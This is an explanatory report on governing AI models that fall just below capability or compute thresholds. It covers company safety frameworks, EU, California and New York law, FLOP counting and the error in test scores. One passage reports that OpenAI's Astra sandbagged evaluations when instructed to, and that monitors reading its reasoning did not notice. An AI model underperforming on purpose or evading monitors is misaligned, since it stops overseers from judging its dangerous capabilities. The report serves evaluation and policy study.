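# How to govern AI systems that fall just below a capability threshold

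## What capability thresholds are and what it means to fall just below one

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in words, at which a company policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards against an AI model's misuse, theft or misbehaviour. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), limiting access, monitoring use, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model). A developer tests a new model and judges from the results whether it has reached the threshold. A near-miss model falls so close below the threshold that this judgement could be wrong, or could be right but out of date within months. A rule with a single threshold treats near-miss models the same as a model with no dangerous ability.

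### The if-then idea

Thresholds of this kind are the "if" half of an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form as follows: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. In the paper's example, the capability is coaching a malicious person, step by step, until they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and may store its weights only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. These requirements do not apply to models without the capability.

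Part of the appeal of thresholds is political. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the sceptic expects to pay for little beyond the tests. Karnofsky also says thresholds help with planning, because a company that forecasts when its models will reach one knows when its security and misuse teams must be ready.

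Anthropic published the first policy built this way, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR. Legislators then adopted this approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for both laws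 and for New York's RAISE Act.

### Three kinds of line

People use the word "threshold" for several different things, and a model can fall just below each of them in a different sense.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), above which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and applying the threshold requires no testing. But computation is only a rough proxy for danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold can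 miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones. It recommends compute as a first filter at best.

Capability thresholds are defined by the dangerous things a model can do. One example is Critical, the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the defenders do not yet know about) in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. These criteria are much closer to the harms people fear than a FLOP count is, but someone still has to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones count as hardened.

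To apply such a description, testers need a cutoff score that they take as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. In one of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement, a model has to debug 41 real faults from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 78.05%, below the "indicative threshold" for High capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

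Someone has to argue that a test's cutoff corresponds to the threshold. But Karnofsky explains that most tests in use set the model an easier task than the one that matters, such as answering biology questions rather than guiding a novice through making a weapon. A model that fails the easier task almost certainly can't do the harder one, but passing is only weak evidence that it can.

Anthropic (2026) reports that its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company accepts that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

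### The cliff at the line

A developer may rely on such an uncertain verdict to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which governs Google DeepMind's models, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In some domains it also defines lower Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but less than severe. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the listed levels, Google deems the model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

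Suppose instead that the assessment puts the model at the critical level for cyberattacks. Google must then develop safeguards against misuse, test how well they hold, and write a safety case, an argument open to scrutiny that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept all this before general release. Google also recommends a security standard for the model's weights that protects against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Two models on either side of the threshold might differ by only a few solved test problems.

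The drop in duties below a threshold is smaller than this comparison suggests, because Google applies its ordinary safety practices to every model and sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to prompt a closer look. But cyberattack and harmful manipulation have no tracked level below the critical one, so in those domains a model goes straight from "no level reached" to the full set of duties.

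Google considers a model below every level acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. That reasoning is sound if the model is actually below every level, but the rule covers any model that the assessment indicates is below. Google acknowledges in the same document that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced, allowed the lighter standard only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a near-miss model would not have qualified. This wording leaves open how far is sufficient, but it at least puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the lighter treatment.

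### Four reasons for a verdict of "below"

The simplest explanation for a low score is that the model is less capable. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that its GPT-5.6 models fell short of the Critical threshold in cybersecurity because the stronger ones could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but, in testing, could not do the whole job on their own. Later results fit that judgement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges from the security lab Irregular, and its successor Astra solved 86.

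A model may also score just below a threshold because of noise. A score of 78.05% means the model fixed 32 of 41 faults, so each fault is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Fixing two more or two fewer by chance would change the score by almost five points, with no change in the model. If the cutoff is within that distance of the score, chance can determine whether the model reaches it.

Testers may also have failed to elicit everything the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what it can do with the best prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, except in AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than it does.

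Finally, a model may fall below a threshold because the model or its developer deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform strategically on evaluations, it did so, and the company's monitors didn't notice even though they read its written reasoning. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but it is not evidence that Astra did so in the tests that decided its classification. A developer can also sandbag by testing half-heartedly, and it has a motive to, because a result below the threshold saves time and money.

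All four produce a score below the threshold, but they call for different remedies. Running the test twenty more times reduces the noise but doesn't narrow the elicitation gap. A better prompt may close part of that gap but do nothing about a model that is holding back.

Even a correct assessment can become outdated, because developers keep training a model after its first release and users connect it to new tools. Google therefore checks later versions for material gains in capability and repeats the full assessment if a gain could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. Evidence that takes a long time to gather is especially likely to be outdated. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk and found that such studies take so long that stronger models are released before the results are ready.

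Capabilities can also rise quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It released Astra on September 3 as its first model at that level.

### Missed crossings and false alarms

An assessment can produce a missed crossing, in which assessors judge a model to be below a threshold it has passed, or a false alarm, in which they judge it to be above a threshold it has not reached. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that the if-then structure is supposed to guard against both errors by introducing safeguards neither before they are needed nor too late. Near the threshold, reducing one error tends to increase the other.

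When evaluators miss that a model has crossed a threshold, the harm falls mainly on outsiders who had no say in the assessment. The catastrophic cyber scenarios that OpenAI plans for include a self-spreading exploit in widely used software and an intrusion into the international financial system with losses in the billions.

A false alarm creates engineering work for the developer and delays release, and the added safeguards block some legitimate requests from users. The effect on users can be small. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely and wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless ones, compared with 94.3% and 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect is larger in cybersecurity, where OpenAI can apply a stricter setting to accounts it considers high-risk and refuse most work that has both defensive and offensive uses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that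 society can be harmed too, because if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

The company that runs the tests bears the full consequences of a false alarm immediately, but only some of the consequences of a missed crossing, perhaps years later. We would expect this to make companies more likely to judge a model to be below the threshold, but the record is more mixed. Companies have sometimes chosen to risk a false alarm. For example, OpenAI applied its High biological safeguards to *ChatGPT agent* without definitive evidence that it had reached the High level.

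How cautiously to treat a model near a threshold depends on how much more damage a missed crossing would do than a false alarm. If it would do nineteen times as much, it makes sense to treat the model as over the line once there is more than a 5% chance that it is. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for that ratio. The Frontier Model Forum considers reliable risk estimates for frontier AI hard to produce, partly because the field, unlike aviation, has no long history of failures to draw on.

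### Why have a line, and why not a lower one

The main argument for keeping thresholds despite this doubt is that a developer sets them before it knows which product they will delay. A regulator could instead judge each model on its merits, but the Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds set in advance, safety decisions become more ad hoc and outsiders have less to hold developers to.

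Some evidence suggests that the commitment affects what developers do. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers against weapons-related content, and it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account of its policy, and it also concedes that the thresholds did much less than it had hoped to build agreement about the risks outside the company. Its current recommendations for the industry rely more on reasoned arguments for safety, though Anthropic admits that this approach means developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

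The other obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Suppose a policy sets the threshold at 100 on a scale of dangerous ability, then moves it to 90. A model at 99 now gets safeguards, but a model at 89 does not, and it raises the same problems that the model at 99 did before. The test is noisy, the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, and the duties still begin all at once, one point above the model's score. Lowering the threshold does help, because a mistake about a model at 89 is less dangerous than a mistake about a model at 99. But it also requires safeguards on every model between 90 and 100 that were designed for an ability those models lack.

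In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold, the tracked level, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Google still treats the risk from a model just below this threshold as acceptable because the model reaches no listed level. But requirements increase less at the tracked level than at the critical level, since Google requires an assessment of the remaining risk at the tracked level and a safety case only at the critical level.

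## Compute thresholds in law and the models beneath them

Legislators in the EU, California and New York have used training compute to decide which developers have safety duties, because developers can estimate it in advance. But a model can stay below a compute threshold and still have the abilities that worried the legislators.

### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers (the companies or people who develop the models and put them on the EU market) must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The amount of computation used in training serves only as evidence of such capabilities. According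 to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act contains no presumption that a model trained with less computation lacks them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs well in advance, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate of training computation before the main training run begins. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider whose estimate falls below 10²⁵ should keep monitoring computation during training and for the rest of the model's life, because any further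 training adds to the total. A model that starts at 9 × 10²⁴ passes the threshold after just over 10²⁴ further operations.

A provider over the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in the class. It submits its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects evidence about capabilities, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because in its view such a model still poses risks that the provider has to manage. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it agrees with the provider. Because the model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, a provider just over 10²⁵ has a better case each year as the leading models improve.

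The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page lists criteria including the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that has millions of users could qualify, and so could one trained with 2 × 10²⁴. A provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

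This power is the Act's main protection against capable models that fall below the threshold, but the Commission can use it only if it knows about them. As the Commission reads the Act, a provider must currently notify it only after passing the compute threshold or making a large enough modification to a model already in the class. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations has no duty to report it, even if it matches the world's best. The Commission would have to notice the benchmark scores itself or hear about them from the panel or a whistleblower. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no model that the Commission has designated this way.

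Until the Commission designates it as having systemic risk, a model just below the threshold carries only the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties start at a much lower level of compute, since the Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Act waives the documentation duties for free and open-source models without systemic risk, so an open model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP has few obligations beyond the copyright policy and the summary. Its provider may volunteer for the safety commitments in the Code of Practice, which include a safety margin for capability tiers.

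### Counting the operations

For a dense language model, in which every parameter (learned number) helps to process every token (a word or part of a word), the European Commission gives an approximate formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to adjust it takes about four more.

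DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs a small correction to this formula. It has 671 billion parameters but is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of them, 37 billion, are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a third of the EU threshold. Someone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model at six times the threshold.

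The Commission's other method is hardware-based. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. If the chips achieved 50% of that speed, as the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the total is 5.0 × 10²⁴ operations. The two methods agree only if the true share was about 33%. The gap doesn't matter for DeepSeek-V3, because both totals are well under 10²⁵. For a run three times as large, the formula would give 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under 10²⁵, and the hardware method would give 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

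The Commission tolerates some of this uncertainty. A provider may use any method that it honestly believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, as long as it documents its assumptions. A reported 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore stand for a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. The guidelines add no safety buffer, so an estimate of 9.9 × 10²⁴ leads to monitoring and an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ leads to notification.

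Providers also have to decide which operations to count. The general rule is to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data (training material written by another model), including samples that the provider throws away. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It may leave out computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data, to run evaluations, or to do exploratory research from which its staff learned how to train more efficiently.

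The counting rules are especially lenient toward distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The student's total need not include the computation used to train the parent. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent with a trillion active parameters, has it write a trillion tokens of private training text, and trains a student on them. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the developer must count. It can leave out the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the parent, so the student can fall well below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model trained with five times the threshold amount.

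### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies modify models that other developers have released. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification changes the original significantly. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the new model is presumed to be in it too. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure applies a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is in the systemic-risk class.

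This test can leave a model above the threshold with no provider who has to report it. Suppose a developer releases an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another company trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the addition is only 31% of the original compute, just under the one-third cutoff. Under the test, the second company isn't a provider, and the first is responsible only for the model it released. If the first developer had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change was significant. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third for now.

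### The EU threshold in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The consolidated texts of Articles 51 and 52 show no amendments, so the 10²⁵ threshold has not changed.

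The EU has kept its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP despite considerable pressure to change it. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the threshold, only a handful of companies were making models in the systemic-risk class. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by the following summer France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass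 the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require changes, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says it prefers to begin with technical discussions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they went to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, takes the requests to mean that the office expects providers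 to have already checked the criteria for systemic risk. A provider just under the threshold would be wise to have its calculation ready.

The office has limited capacity to search for unreported models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If tens of models pass the threshold, the unit has roughly one person per model, even if it examines no models below the threshold.

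Some developers may adopt safety policies anyway. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). These match four of the five risks the Commission names in describing the duties for systemic-risk models, and DeepSeek also calls them "systemic risks". That suggests the company had the EU rules in mind, but DeepSeek does not say so in the announcement, and other developers' policies cover much the same risks.

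### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at practice tasks. A company that has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

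A company's duties under the act depend on which test it narrowly misses. If its largest model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it has none, however high its revenue. If its model used 1.1 × 10²⁶ and its revenue was $490 million, it must still publish basic information about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a framework explaining how it assesses dangerous capabilities, or send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The revenue test spares small companies this heavier paperwork, though low revenue does not make a company's model any less dangerous.

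New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, originally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so it would have covered some of the distilled models that the EU count leaves out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought its scope close to California's, including the $500 million revenue test. Companies will have 72 hours to report safety incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how New York treats borderline developers.

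Unlike the EU, neither state can designate a model that falls below its compute threshold. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP faces all of the EU's duties for systemic risk and none of California's. The two state laws give a company just below the compute threshold more certainty than the EU does, but they give the state no power to respond if the company's model turns out to be dangerous.

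### Federal intervention without a number

The US federal government had its own compute threshold until Executive Order 14110 was revoked. In 2026 it intervened in particular releases without publishing a new threshold. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

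Under this approach a developer cannot train to just below a threshold, because it doesn't know where the threshold is. The government can also respond to what a model can do, whatever its FLOP count. However, a developer cannot tell whether its next release will attract an intervention, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The EU's designation power gives officials similar flexibility, but the Commission must apply published criteria, and the provider can ask it to reconsider.

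### Why computation and capability diverge

The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, shows this pattern in data on 231 language models. Models with larger training runs tend to predict the next token better. The relationship is weaker for the specific abilities that capability thresholds describe, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. According to the study, computation gives some guide to performance averaged over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them.

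Training methods also improve, so the computation needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the level of the EU threshold, would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, one twenty-seventh as much. Developers have mostly used these gains to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones, and the computation used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while the models below it become more capable than those it originally covered.

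Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it can greatly improve specific skills with relatively little computation. DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V3 further, producing the reasoning model R1. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's total computation went into training after the main run. That would raise the total from the 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculated above to roughly 4.1 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well on reasoning tests as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. On that evidence, R1 arguably had "high-impact capabilities" when it came out. The Commission never had to decide whether it did, because the EU's duties did not yet apply.

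Developers and users can also use more computation when running a model. A model that works on a problem for an hour, or tries it a hundred times and keeps the best attempt, may solve it even if a single quick answer would be wrong. This computation does not count towards the training total unless the developer uses the answers to train a model. Two models with the same FLOP count can therefore differ widely in what they can do for a user willing to pay for more computing time.

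### Staying under the threshold on purpose

A developer close to a threshold has a reason to stop just short of it. Cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 9.5 × 10²⁴ would hardly weaken the model, and would spare the company the EU's duties for systemic risk unless the Commission designated the model anyway. A developer could also lower the counted figure by distilling a large model, moving compute from training to research experiments, or choosing the lower of two honest estimates. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of what counts encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

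That is a prediction, and there is no documented case of a developer keeping a model under a legal compute threshold to avoid duties. DeepSeek-V3's low total is poor evidence of avoidance. The company had an obvious reason to use less computation, because US export controls limited the chips it could buy. If it had only wanted to avoid the EU rules, it could have used almost three times as much and still stayed under the EU threshold.

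The lack of evidence doesn't show that avoidance is rare, because few people outside the companies could detect it. The usual sign would be a cluster of models just below the threshold. French firms, for example, cluster at 49 employees because extra labour duties begin at 50. Finding such a cluster would require reliable training compute totals for many models, and most leading developers don't publish these. Erben and colleagues note that among the makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its computation.

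Avoiding a threshold would also put a frontier company at a disadvantage, because with current methods a developer that uses much less computation generally gets a weaker model. For this reason, the study describes compute thresholds as fairly hard to circumvent. A company planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to give up more than nine-tenths of it to stay below the EU threshold. Developers who would have landed near the threshold anyway are the most tempted to avoid it.

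To catch false or careless reports, Erben and colleagues recommend that providers submit both the hardware estimate and the formula estimate, since a large gap between the two would be a reason to question the report. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported computation, and protecting whistleblowers. The AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, but the 2025 guidelines let providers choose just one estimation method.

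### Computation as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds acknowledge most of these problems. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure available for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold also exempts almost every small developer without requiring them to test for dangerous capabilities.

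Erben and colleagues, including Heim, make the narrower claim that a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models and badly for tracking a fixed level of ability over time. They recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the current figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and regulators can examine only a limited number. They accept an imperfect threshold because the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

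Critics object to relying on one number at all. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, regards the compute thresholds as a departure from the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, argues that compute is a poor guide to capability, that capability is a poor guide to risk, and that FLOP is a flawed measure of compute. Cohere has a commercial interest in how regulators set thresholds, but the R1 example supports its first point, and the gap between the formula and hardware estimates for DeepSeek-V3 supports its third.

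These objections are stronger against a threshold that settles a model's status than against one that only starts an inquiry. In the EU, a provider whose model is over 10²⁵ but unremarkable can submit evidence and ask to leave the class, so the law can correct a false alarm. It is less able to catch a capable model below the threshold, because the provider has no duty to come forward and the Commission has few people to search for it. Raising the figure to 10²⁶ would free staff to study the largest models, but the Commission would then also have to find the models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ for itself. Erben and colleagues propose comparing a model's performance with its reported computation to catch false reports. The same comparison could help find capable models below the threshold, and it would have flagged R1, whose developer had no need to hide anything.

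## How a written threshold becomes a test score, and how much error the score carries

A capability threshold avoids the problems of counting FLOP, but it is a written description, so testers can't measure a model against it directly. Instead, they choose a task that stands in for the ability, decide what score would be worrying, run the model on the task, and judge from the result whether it has reached the threshold. A mistake at any step can lead them to misclassify a model that falls just below the threshold.

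### From a sentence to four tests

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. A direct test of Critical would require designing such a threat, so OpenAI instead asks what holds experts back. It hypothesises that the obstacles include coming up with ideas and designing new pathogens, and its tests for Critical all concern design.

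The industry calls this approach a bottleneck assessment, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). If a model can't remove an obstacle in an attacker's way, the risk stays low even if anyone can use the model.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests for the Critical threshold, each built on laboratory results. In the capsid test, the model is given measurements for 5,000 variants of the protein shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, and predicts how well 1,100 others will package. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for random guessing. In the SHP2 test, the model predicts how single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function, and the score, R², is the share of the variation that its predictions account for. The coronavirus test concerns which bat coronaviruses can enter cells through which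 mammals' receptors. In the phage test, the model predicts which mutations will appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host's DNA. The score measures how improbable the model rated the mutations that did appear, so lower is better.

| Test | Cutoff for Critical | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, helpful-only | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsid packaging | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 | 0.534 |
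| SHP2 function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Phage evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | 11.35 | 12.9 |

OpenAI does not train the helpful-only version to refuse dangerous requests. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model from Astra's generation. Where OpenAI tested both versions of Astra, it used the result nearer the cutoff. No result crossed its cutoff, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology, but it kept the safeguards for High.

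### Where the cutoffs come from

For three of these tests, OpenAI says setting a cutoff is difficult. It settled on 0.60 for SHP2, 0.75 for the coronaviruses and 9.40 for the phages after rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts. For the phage test, it also used a statistical baseline that predicts new mutations from those that recurred elsewhere in the experiment. The capsid cutoff comes from "internal and external expert guidance". OpenAI calls all four cutoffs preliminary and expects to change them and its methods as it learns more.

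The surveyed experts had no model known to be at Critical against which to check their beliefs. Suppose the 14 had each proposed a cutoff for SHP2, and their answers had a standard deviation of 0.15. The average would have a standard error of 0.15/√14, or 0.04, but that figure would reflect only the disagreement among them. If they all misjudged how much protein prediction would help an attacker, asking 140 experts would reduce the standard error without correcting the mistake.

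OpenAI instead bases its test cutoffs for High on experts' scores. On three of the four tests, the cutoff is roughly the 80th percentile of those scores. On the fourth, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would receive. These cutoffs are easier to defend as measurements, but they are only loosely connected to the threshold. High concerns whether a novice could succeed with the model's help, and a model that scores below most virologists on written questions might still give a novice enough help to succeed.

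Astra passed three of the four cutoffs for High. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treats it as High, but says that laboratory trials with people may eventually change that conclusion.

### How far a score can move by chance

A test contains a limited number of questions, and a different set would have produced a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

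SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of questions the model answered correctly and n is the number of questions. If the questions are independent, the score is within about two standard errors of the model's true success rate 95% of the time.

One of the tests for the High threshold, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Astra scored 48.4%, so the standard error is √(0.484 × 0.516/156), or 4.0 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of the score gives a range of about 40% to 56%. The cutoff is 36.4%, three standard errors below the score, so Astra seems to be safely above it.

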